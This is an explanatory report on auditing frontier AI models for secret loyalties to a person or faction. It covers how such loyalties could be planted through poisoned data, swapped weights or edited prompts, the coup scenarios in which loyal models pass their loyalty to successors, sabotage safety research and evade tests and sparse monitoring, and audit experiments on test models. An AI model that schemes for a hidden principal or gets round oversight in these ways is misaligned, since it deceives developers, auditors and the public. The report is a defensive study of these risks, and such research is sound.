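# Auditing frontier AI models for secret loyalties to a person or faction

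## What a secret loyalty is and who could insert one

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build them, and people use them to write, program, look things up and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model has a secret loyalty if somebody has deliberately trained it to serve a particular person, company, state or faction without telling its other developers, its auditors or its users. Most of the time it would behave like any other model, but in certain circumstances, which might be rare or might come up in every conversation, it would favour the party it serves.

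There is no publicly known, confirmed case of a secret loyalty in a deployed frontier model. The worry has grown because so much work now relies on so few models, and anyone who secretly controlled a widely used one would influence a great deal of that work at once. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on covert tampering with AI systems, cites figures showing that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, and that the value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

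An auditor who suspects a secret loyalty can examine the model's answers, its internals, its training data, and the records of who handled the model and the data. The most expensive option is to do a second training run and compare it with the original. How much each method can reveal depends a good deal on the kind of loyalty.

### The definition and its two axes

This report uses the definition from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. A model is secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, called the "principal", and nobody has disclosed this to operators (the businesses or agencies that deploy the model), auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or anyone else with enough power to gain access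 to the model. Writers on the subject usually add that somebody must have put the loyalty there on purpose, which matters because models also pick up odd attachments by accident.

For experiments one needs something measurable, and Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, offer it. Take a principal A and an activation condition c, meaning the circumstances in which the loyalty shows. Take also a baseline, the same model without the loyalty. The loyalty is then a difference between two probabilities:

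D(c) = P(the loyal model's output favours A, given c) − P(the baseline's output favours A, given c)

For what they call a narrow secret loyalty, this difference is clearly positive when c is present and roughly zero when c is absent. They also require that the loyalty exist before deployment, that the model not reveal it, and that it cause harm when active.

An auditor who never produces c will measure a difference of zero, even after thousands of questions. An auditor also needs a baseline to compute the difference, since an untampered model favours A some of the time too. Auditors rarely have an untampered copy of the model, so they need a matched control. This can be another model that is similar in other respects, or another politician or company of similar standing about whom they ask the same questions.

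Secret loyalties vary along two axes. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty affects behaviour, from a single fixed phrase to every conversation. Action breadth is the freedom the model has in serving its principal, from one fixed output to whatever seems useful at the time. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) gives examples of three of the four combinations of narrow and broad. The fourth, a fixed trigger with a fixed response, is already familiar from research on backdoors.

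| | One fixed kind of action | Free choice of action |
|---|---|---|
| **Active only in narrow circumstances** | A coding model inserts one particular security flaw when a certain password appears in its input. | A model works normally until its task is research on AI safety. Then it sabotages the work and arranges for its successor to share its loyalty. |
| **Always active** | Whoever is asking, the model drops its usual refusals if the request would benefit the principal. | In every task the model looks for openings to help the principal, and takes any step that it rates as unlikely to be noticed. |

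What an audit can detect depends largely on when a loyalty activates and how freely the model chooses its actions. A narrow activation condition is hard to find by chance, but once someone finds it, the evidence is clear and anyone can repeat the test. A loyalty that is always active leaves some trace in every sample of the model's work, though the trace may be so faint that it shows only in statistics over many samples. If the model chooses freely how to act on its loyalty, an auditor has no fixed output to search for and has to check whether the model's varied choices benefit the same party. Experimenters have so far built mostly narrow loyalties, such as Lamerton and Roger's models that favour a particular politician. Banerjee worries most about the other kinds, and in spring 2026 it was still an open question whether existing methods could produce them at all.

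A model with a password that switches off all its safeguards is a borderline case, because it has no fixed principal and serves whoever holds the password. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note by Tom Davidson, treats this as much less alarming than a standing loyalty but possibly much harder to defend against.

### Four things that look similar

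An ordinary backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the response in advance. With a more open-ended loyalty, the attacker chooses only whose interests the model serves, and the model infers when and how to act from information about the principal and the situation. Tools that detect backdoors by searching for a short, fixed trigger then have no such trigger to find. The two categories overlap, however. Banerjee and Aarne attribute the difference mainly to the model's ability, since the same planted training data might give a weak model a crude bias and a much stronger one a capacity for scheming.

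Open ideological bias is a consistent slant, such as one towards the views of the Chinese Communist Party. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying form of tampering because it shows up everywhere, and evaluators can detect it by asking repeatedly about sensitive topics. They acknowledge that it is harder to agree on what counts as neutral and to remove the slant afterwards. In principle, bias could be distinguished from loyalty if the party reversed a policy. A merely biased model would keep defending the old position, while a loyal model that learned of the reversal would adopt the new one.

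Developers and operators declare some loyalties. A shop's chatbot, for example, recommends the shop's own goods, and everybody knows why. Some developers publish a model specification, a document that describes how the model should behave and whose instructions take priority. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, since the public can see them and object. Finding these loyalties doesn't require a detector, but they can still be dangerous, as the argument about coups below shows.

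A goal that a model acquires by accident is the hardest of the four to tell apart. Researchers found, for instance, that models they had fine-tuned only on insecure code became hostile in conversations unrelated to code, which they named emergent misalignment. Kwon and colleagues think defenders can exploit the fact that a secret loyalty, unlike such a diffuse fault, has a specific beneficiary. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidate beneficiaries among senior officials in rival and allied states and the heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 candidates in total if every technical insider with access to training is included. Auditors can at least test a list of that length, but they can't test the endless ways in which a model could go wrong by itself.

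I would not lean too hard on the number.

Besides the names of possible principals, an auditor needs to recreate the circumstances in which the loyalty would show, so testing one name properly means testing it across many kinds of task. Accidents can also produce behaviour that looks just like favouritism towards a principal. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 was found to look up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, which the company called unintended. Behaviour alone may not show whether anyone intended the favouritism, so the auditor also needs to know how the model was developed.

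### How a frontier model is made, and where someone could intervene

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next fragment of a text. In pretraining, developers gather trillions of such fragments from web pages, books and computer code, and adjust the weights step by step until the predictions are good. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers then fine-tune it on a smaller collection of examples of the kind of answer they want. In reinforcement learning, human raters, another model or an automatic test score the model's attempts at tasks, and developers adjust the weights further to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

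Developers periodically save a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. To release the model, the company loads a checkpoint onto its servers and usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that precede every conversation and that users normally do not see. The company keeps training the model and releasing new versions while the public uses it.

Someone could tamper with a model at several of these points, but outsiders can reach only the pretraining data, much of which comes from the public internet. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, after which users could get past the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne call this method "spray and pray" because an outsider cannot control whether the planted text survives filtering or has the intended effect.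 They are unsure whether it could ever instil a sophisticated loyalty.

Data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it generally requires an insider. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than pretraining data. Companies know that outsiders try to poison internet data, but may give less thought to their own employees doing so.

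A third possibility is that an insider trains a different model elsewhere and swaps its weights in for the legitimate ones, without tampering with any data. Crude edits to existing weights tend to be detectable because the model's error rate jumps compared with the logged checkpoints, but a competent substitute need not show such a jump. A January 2026 note from Forethought described companies that audit their models after training but do not reliably prevent anyone from swapping a deployed one. Davidson suspected that frontier companies were in this position, but offered no evidence. If he was right, replacement was probably the easiest route, and defending against it requires record-keeping and security rather than machine learning.

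Finally, an insider could alter the system prompt. This would not strictly be a trained disposition, because the weights would not change, but users would see the same behavior as if the loyalty had been trained into the model. An auditor who examined only the weights would miss the loyalty.

Timing matters for any attacker who inserts a loyalty through training. Banerjee points out that months of legitimate training may wear away a loyalty inserted early. The end of training is hard to target when developers keep updating the model after release. These updates also complicate auditing, because a clean result is evidence only about the checkpoint tested, and the company may be serving another one a month later.

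### Kinds of access, and why researchers build disloyal models

Auditors distinguish two levels of access. In a black-box audit, they can only give the model inputs and read its outputs. In a white-box audit, they can also examine its weights and its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. White-box access gives auditors more to examine, but it generally requires the developer's cooperation unless the developer has published the weights.

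If either kind of audit finds nothing, the model may have no secret loyalty, or the method may be too weak to detect one. Because there is no confirmed real case to practise on, researchers test their methods by giving a model a known hidden behaviour, handing it to a team that does not know what the behaviour is, and counting how often the team finds it. They call such a test model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Davidson proposes running this as a contest in which a red team plants a behaviour, a blue team looks for it, and each side improves in response to the other.

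Auditors can measure how often a method succeeds by trying it on test models, which is very useful. However, the measured rate applies only to the kinds of loyalty the red team thought of and managed to plant. An attacker who knows the auditor's methods can keep adjusting the model until it passes, so a test that doesn't let the red team do the same will overstate how well the method works.

### Who might do it

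Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers. States have money, skilled hackers and a record of covert operations against industrial control systems, and the main restraint on them is the diplomatic damage from getting caught. Insiders, meaning anyone with authorised access to the training data, code or weights, come next and are rated moderately likely. The two groups overlap because intelligence services recruit insiders.

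Opportunities to insert a secret loyalty differ by rank within a company. Engineers handle the data and training runs directly, and their work attracts less attention than an executive's. Executives may be unable to write the code themselves, but they can often override security controls, explain away unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of what concentrated power without accountability can lead to. Fear of punishment should deter ordinary staff more than leaders, but the law is patchy even for staff. The US Economic Espionage Act clearly covers work for a foreign government, but to Banerjee and Aarne's knowledge, nobody has tested in court whether computer-fraud law applies to an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

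They also list terrorist groups and AI agents with their own goals. Terrorist groups might try to insert a secret loyalty but would probably manage only crude poisoning of public data. AI agents might tamper with the training of their successors. They give little attention to criminals seeking money, since ransomware pays better for less work.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, ranks the likely principals differently. Its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, puts an executive at a leading AI company first, ahead of officials, senior employees and foreign powers. Much of the disagreement is probably about timing. At present, planting a loyalty in a prominent model takes a lot of technical work, and an executive would need accomplices who might talk. Davidson and his co-authors are considering a later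 stage, when AI systems do most of the research and the executive can order them to plant the loyalty. By May 2026 Banerjee was listing company leaders and states together, and he expected several states to have covert insiders at the frontier companies by the time AI research is automated.

### The argument that a secret loyalty could enable a coup

Forethought argues that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to process paperwork, and their reluctance has often stopped illegal seizures of power. If AI systems replace enough of these people, that safeguard disappears, and whoever commands the systems needs no supporters.

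A head of state could openly gain the loyalty of AI systems if the military or civil service used systems that simply obey him. Society may foresee this and forbid it, but secret loyalties would get around the prohibition. Forethought imagines a chief executive whose company has replaced its researchers with obedient AI systems. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation then designs its successors to be loyal too, until descendants of the original systems are running military equipment. The loyal systems need not make up the whole force, since historically a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

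The three authors accept that armies will test the AI systems they buy, but give reasons why the tests might fail. Military buyers might have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to the model's internals and training data. The leading company might be the only one with the expertise to vet its own product. The company's internal systems could also have become secretly loyal years before any procurement, and could then put great effort into helping their successors pass the tests.

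The argument is a chain of conditional steps, and the authors attach no probabilities to them. It requires AI far more capable than that of 2025, wide deployment in armies and governments, and a developer whose lead is large enough that no outsider can check its work. The authors say that having several comparable developers would make the risk significantly smaller. I find the assumption of control the least secure step.

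ling what a loyalty means across many generations: a copy of a copy may preserve something other than what the first principal wanted. Forethought does allow for a version of this, in which the plotter succeeds with AI systems that only appear loyal and then loses power to them.

### Three conditions, and the passage to successors

Banerjee identifies three conditions that must all hold for a secret loyalty to cause a catastrophe.

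Banerjee's first condition, which he calls the loyalty condition, is that the attacker must be able to train the loyalty he intends. The model has to understand the principal's goal, which Banerjee thinks today's models can already do or soon will. The training also has to generalise as planned. An attacker who wants discreet support for one dictator might end up with a model that praises dictators in general, which would expose the loyalty. Banerjee sees little sign that this problem will stop attackers, since the loyalties planted in two recent studies worked as intended and did not generalise further. Those studies tested narrow loyalties, though, so they provide little evidence about a model that has to serve someone's interests by its own judgement in situations its trainer never foresaw.

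Banerjee is least sure of the concealment condition. A human spy can plan silently and communicate privately, but a model that reasons in written text leaves its reasoning for others to read, and a company can deny it any unmonitored channel. He compares such a model to a sleeper agent permanently wired to a brain scanner. He expects the company's advantage to shrink as models improve.

The remaining condition is that the model can act on its loyalty, which requires both ability and the right position. He names three abilities, any one of which might be enough: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, and control over robots or other physical systems. He considers persuasion speculative and physical control distant, so automated AI research is the first dangerous threshold in his account. Forethought's note also puts the start of the danger at the point when AI matches human experts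 at AI research.

A secretly loyal model in a minor role can do limited damage, and each attempt risks exposure. Once models train their successors, a loyal model's best strategy would be to behave well and pass its loyalty on to the next model. Each generation would be more capable and hold more responsible positions than the last, without the attacker having to intervene again. A single successful insertion could therefore outlast the attacker's access to the company.

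Banerjee also expects attackers to use automated researchers to insert secret loyalties. The human attacker must at some point tell the AI what to do, so he argues that a company could monitor the messages its people send to its AI systems instead of trying to police everything the systems do. This works only if the logs cover everyone, and he notes that senior executives, who are among his chief suspects, can bypass monitoring.

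He also thinks rival companies' models could check one another, since they are unlikely to all be loyal to the same principal. That protection fails if one company gets far ahead of the others, which he considers more likely than not.

### Whether the sophisticated form is still out of reach

Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on somebody's behalf, but might gain them in the near future. They considered ordinary backdoors already feasible. By November, their judgement about scheming had become hard to defend as stated.

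The evidence comes from *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. On awareness, they report that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour accordingly. Standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. On agency, they cite AI agents that had tried to hack government websites and outside companies. These findings concern misaligned agents with no planted loyalty, but the abilities involved are much the same as those Banerjee and Aarne found missing.

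AI models also have more opportunity than before to insert a secret loyalty. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 90% of the code the company merges, and that by Anthropic's own estimate it led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. A secretly loyal model in that position would handle much of its successor's training with very little human review.

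People still set the higher-level direction of research and make the consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. The companies expect to hand over the rest in 2027 or 2028. Nobody has publicly shown a frontier model that uses its own judgement to serve a chosen principal across many kinds of work. The demonstrations that Kwon and colleagues cite used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and instilled only narrow loyalties.

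## Observations of deployed models that favour a person or a government

Several widely used models have visibly favoured a particular person, company or government. Public evidence does not show that any of them has a secret loyalty, mainly because nobody has shown that anyone deliberately trained them to do this. Slanted training data, a model's information about who built it, or an openly announced government policy can produce the same behaviour. In each case people noticed the behaviour first and argued about its cause afterwards, as they would in a real investigation.

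### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days users noticed that when they asked it about contentious subjects, it sometimes searched X, the social network Musk owns, for his posts before it answered. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with documenting this first. He counted 64 citations in one answer about Israel and the Palestinians, and 54 of them concerned Musk's views. TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour on other controversial topics. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed it with a question about colonising Mars.

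In *Grok* (2025), the independent researcher Simon Willison reports using a paid account to ask Grok 4, in one word, whom it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. The model's displayed reasoning included a statement that it had no personal opinions and a search for Musk's stance as possible context. It then answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments despite the one-word limit.

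Grok's system prompt does not appear to explain this behaviour. Grok would repeat the prompt on request, and Willison found no mention of Musk in it or in the instructions for the search tool. The prompt asked for sources representing all parties to a controversy. Willison's best guess was that Grok had the information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and reasoned from those facts when asked for its own opinion.

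On 15 July xAI gave much the same account. It said that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said so it could align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), xAI also promised to fix the underlying model, which suggests that the prompt was not the only cause.

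The effect of wording supports xAI's explanation, since a trained rule to promote Musk's views shouldn't depend much on whether the user writes "you" or "one". But this is a handful of runs, and the answers varied even when the wording stayed the same. The explanation also leaves open why the model treated its owner's opinions as a stand-in for its own. Training may have rewarded this, intentionally or not, and only people at xAI could check. Someone competent who was trying to hide a loyalty would be unlikely to let the model show its searches to every user, but a clumsy attempt to please Musk is harder to rule out.

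### Models that favour whoever they are told built them

If Grok's habit came from information about its maker, other models might favour their makers too. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested this in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, with 72 experiments and about 41,000 queries to eight models. In their main task, which comes from psychology, they gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of strongly positive and strongly negative words, then asked it to write one of the names after each word. The score is the share of words on which the model favoured its own side, so 0.5 means no preference.

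On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o scored 0.90 against Claude and 0.98 against Gemini. Through the API, which programmers use to build on a model, it scored 0.51 and 0.53, and the preference disappeared.

The researchers traced the difference to the system prompt. The website's prompt apparently begins by telling the model that it is ChatGPT and that OpenAI trained it, while the bare API doesn't provide that information. Asked through the API which version of Claude it was, GPT-4o answered Claude 2.0. Adding a line that identified the model as ChatGPT restored the scores to 0.91 and 0.94. A line falsely identifying it as the rival lowered both below 0.01, an almost total preference for the other company's model. A false label also reversed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for itself over Claude, but only reduced its preference for itself over GPT to about neutral.

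The same relabelling shifted the models' preferences between companies, but it much less reliably shifted their preferences between the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

| Model and preference | Told its true identity | Told it is the competing model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Anthropic | 0.91 | 0.08 |
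| GPT-4o: Altman over Pichai | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o: Altman over Amodei | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Altman | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Lehr and colleagues claim in their abstract that models overwhelmingly favoured their own chief executives, which is too strong for these results. GPT-4o preferred Pichai to Altman even when it had the correct information about its maker, and Gemini preferred Pichai whichever label it was given. Lehr and colleagues attribute this to how well known each man is. The finding that models favour their own company is much firmer. Even models told that they were "Kingo", a fictitious model from a fictitious company called Ramp AI, preferred Ramp AI, although their training data can't have contained any praise of it.

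Word associations may not carry over into decisions, so the researchers also posed as executives seeking advice. They asked the models to rate job candidates who had praised one AI model or another, security software that ran on one or another, and the safety of medical chatbots. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave the higher rating to the option linked with their assigned identity. The gaps were mostly under a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o, for example, when told it was ChatGPT, gave 5.17 to a candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. Because the models' ratings vary so little, the researchers calculate that these small gaps still favour the self-linked option about 66% of the time. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely changed this preference.

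An auditor who had tested GPT-4o only through the bare API would have found no such preference. The identity line acted as an activation condition, although nobody had planted it as one. Auditors also have an easy test, which is to tell the model that a different company made it. A loyalty trained towards one particular company should persist, whereas a preference for "whoever made me" should shift to the new company. For example, an auditor could tell Grok 4 that another company built it and check whose posts it searches for. If the searches changed to match, that would be evidence against a fixed loyalty to Musk, but it wouldn't show how the model came to defer to its maker. Lehr and colleagues found self-preference in models from seven developers, which makes a common cause in how companies train models more likely than seven separate efforts to plant a loyalty.

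*Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models from different laboratories and found that a reporting relationship alone biased their recommendations towards the supervisor's personal interests. The models had no instruction to favour the supervisor, and the bias persisted when they were told to be objective. A company's internal model that reports to its chief executive could therefore look loyal to him even if nobody had tampered with it. To tell this bias from a planted loyalty, an auditor would have to repeat the test with somebody else as the supervisor.

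### Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

Two months before Grok 4 came out, someone deliberately changed what Grok told the public. On 14 May 2025 the Grok account on X, which replies to users' posts, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them.

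xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then announced that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. IT-Online reproduces most of the statement. It admits that the change had bypassed the company's review process and promises three measures: publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, new checks so that employees can't alter the prompt without review, and a monitoring team on duty around the clock. The company did not name the person responsible, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that it didn't say what had happened to the staff involved either.

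The change was confirmed, deliberate and undisclosed, and was made by someone with access, so it meets much of the definition of a secret loyalty. But it affected only the prompt, and nobody has identified a principal whom it served.

An incident in February 2025 comes closer in one respect, because the beneficiary is obvious. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, an xAI engineer had instructed Grok to censor posts that accused Musk of spreading misinformation. Users of X noticed before the company acted. Willison's blog also preserves a since-deleted post in which Igor Babuschkin of xAI attributed one prompt change to an employee who thought it would help and made it without asking anyone for confirmation. The chatbot's output would look the same whether the employee had acted on their own initiative, on a hint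 or on an order.

Investigators can explain a change caused by a prompt edit fairly quickly, because a prompt is readable text and a company can keep its history. The published history may be incomplete, though. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic material, and xAI blamed several lines in Grok's instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend the politically correct. Willison pointed out that this line was missing from the prompts xAI had been publishing, and he blamed the company's habit of updating the public copy by hand. He also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that the prompt explained very much, since similar edits don't push other companies' models into racism. If Bicking is right, part of the cause lay in training, and even a complete record of prompts wouldn't reveal it.

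### State narratives in Chinese models

Researchers have tested models for favouritism towards a government far more systematically than for favouritism towards a person. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

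The underlying rates are lower than readers might expect from that ratio. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one dataset from the evaluation, DeepSeek's V3.1 matched party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3% for the American models. In English, V3.1's rate was only about twice that of the American models.

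CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model's answers aligned with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions since its earlier evaluation, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

CAISI has an interest in the result. Its mandate includes looking for malign foreign influence in rival countries' AI, and the announcement of the DeepSeek findings quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The result also depends on someone's judgment of which statements count as misleading narratives. European testers found a similar pattern, which makes the result more credible. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from the Asia-focused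 think tank CEIAS, found party messaging in about one in three of Kimi's answers on politically sensitive topics and one in four of DeepSeek's. Across the ten most affected topics, the rate of significant party framing rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin. The subject of the question triggered the framing, whichever country the question was about. Sarah Cook, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, quotes a warning from Estonia's foreign intelligence service that DeepSeek hides key information and inserts Chinese propaganda when the subject is Estonian security.

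Open policy is the best explanation here. China regulates what AI models may say on political subjects, and *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* argues that the patterns reflect deliberate state policy. This is convincing because the rules are public. The models' answers alone could also come from training on a great deal of Chinese state media, and either explanation would predict the stronger effect in Mandarin.

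The same article describes a case that policy seems to explain less well. In an audit, the non-profit Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's replies were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian replies endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. Chinese policy may extend to this, but Russian-language training text full of Russian state media seems at least as likely a cause.

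One way to distinguish censorship from ignorance is to check whether a model can give the true answer under other conditions. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a knowing falsehood if, for example, the model reliably states the opposite without the pressure to lie. The paper reports that some prominent open-weight models lie about politically sensitive topics under pressure, and that these lies can be detected from the models' internal activations. Some later stage of training is a better explanation for such answers than a gap in the training data.

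It is less clear whether such a slant passes to new models. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it (trained to imitate its outputs) described internment-type facilities. The blog essay *The Bias Lives in the Weights* summarises evidence that the censorship can persist. After Perplexity, a search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove it, the refusals came back under adversarial questioning.

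An open slant could also hide a secret loyalty. If a Chinese model had a narrow disposition to help one faction within the Communist Party, auditors might well attribute its support for that faction's positions to the censorship they already expected, unless they compared how it treated rival factions.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A complete prompt history would show whether and when somebody told the model to favour a party. The prompt history was enough to locate the May 2025 change. Grok 4's prompt in July contained no such instruction, so the cause had to be its training or how it combined its information about xAI with the user's question.

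Earlier checkpoints could narrow down the cause. If Grok's searches for Musk's opinions had appeared abruptly after one round of fine-tuning, investigators would know which training examples and scoring rules to read. If a checkpoint from before fine-tuning already deferred to its maker as soon as it had a label, the cause would more likely be internet text in general. xAI could make these comparisons, but outsiders can only log a model's answers over time, which shows when they changed but not why. *The Bias Lives in the Weights* reports that one such logging project, AI Watchman, found that DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan changed between February and April 2025, and that GPT-4.1 began refusing questions about Israel that it had answered before. No release note mentioned the changes.

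Training records can show which examples taught the behaviour, but examples that flatter an executive might come from a plot, an employee's sincere opinion or a contractor's guess at what the client wanted. To find out which, investigators need messages, approvals and testimony about the people who chose the data.

### The absence of a confirmed case

As of December 2026, there is no public, confirmed case of anyone deliberately training a loyalty into a frontier model. The February prompt change had a beneficiary but did not alter the model's weights. The tampering with DeepSeek's R1 that Banerjee and Aarne cite did alter the weights, but it let users bypass the safeguards and did not make the model loyal to anyone.

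How much comfort to take from this depends on how likely a real case would have been to come to light. Let p be the probability, before looking, that some deployed model has a secret loyalty, and d the chance that the public would have learned of it by now if so. After a period in which nothing has come out, the probability is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 5%, an illustrative value, the silence lowers the probability to about 0.5% when d is 90%, but only to about 4.5% when d is 10%.

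The known cases give a poor idea of d because they were easy to see. Ordinary users noticed Grok displaying its searches for Musk's posts and bringing up South Africa in conversations about baseball. They would have nothing to notice if a loyalty affected a model's behaviour only in rare circumstances and left no trace in its displayed reasoning. Even auditors who know there is a loyalty to look for can miss it, as *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found with test models.

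## Experiments that test a model only through its answers

The lack of confirmed cases would mean more if anyone knew how often auditors catch secret loyalties. Researchers can measure this only on test models whose loyalties they already know. In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger did so for loyalty to one person in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, using only the models' inputs and outputs, which is all that most outsiders get from a commercial model. The audits almost never exposed the loyalty unless the auditors started with the name of the person the model served.

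### Three small models loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger planted the same loyalty in three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The three versions have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights (1.5B, 7B and 32B). Each was loyal to a politician the researchers call A. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help A, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence or sabotage. With other users it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

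To check that the loyalty had taken hold, they ran each model through 200 conversations that met this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, found the loyal behaviour in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of them, from the smallest model to the largest. When the subject was A but the user had no extreme intentions, it found the behaviour in at most 2.5% of conversations. When a user with extreme intentions supported some other politician, the behaviour appeared in one of 300 conversations across all three models.

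The 70% is probably a little high. When the researchers labelled 50 conversations by hand, they disagreed with the judge five times, and each time the judge had reported a loyalty that wasn't there. Of 14 conversations that met the condition and the judge had marked as loyal, they confirmed 12. If that ratio holds, the true rate is about 60%. That is still a strong effect, and an auditor who came across the right kind of conversation would very likely see the loyalty within three tries.

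Ordinary use gives almost no chance of that. On a sample of real chats between the public and a chatbot, the three models' word-by-word predictions differed from the original Qwen models' by less than 0.005 nats on average. (This measure, the KL divergence, is zero when two models predict identically.)

### Five levels of auditor knowledge

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models as if they knew less than they did. They defined five levels of knowledge, from an auditor who knows only that models can have hidden objectives to one who knows both the principal and the activation condition. For each level, they wrote questions using only what an auditor at that level would know. No independent team took part, so the people who wrote the questions already knew the principal and the activation condition.

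They tried five question techniques:

- They asked the model directly whom it served, when, and what it did for them.
- They wrote the opening words of the model's reply themselves, ending at a point such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue.
- They did the same inside a space that the model might treat as its private notes.
- They dropped the chat format, so that the model simply continued a text about an assistant with a secret loyalty.
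- They let the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own, and so question itself.

They put ten questions per technique to each model, three times each, which makes 150 answers per model at every level.

Lamerton and Roger also ran 20 audits per model at each level with Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source program that automates this kind of audit, and read the transcripts themselves. In Petri, an AI agent plays users and software tools in long conversations with the model under test, then scores and summarises the model's behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in May 2026 it handed the program to the non-profit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

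| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty (five question techniques) | Petri audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| 3 | The activation condition, but not the principal | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
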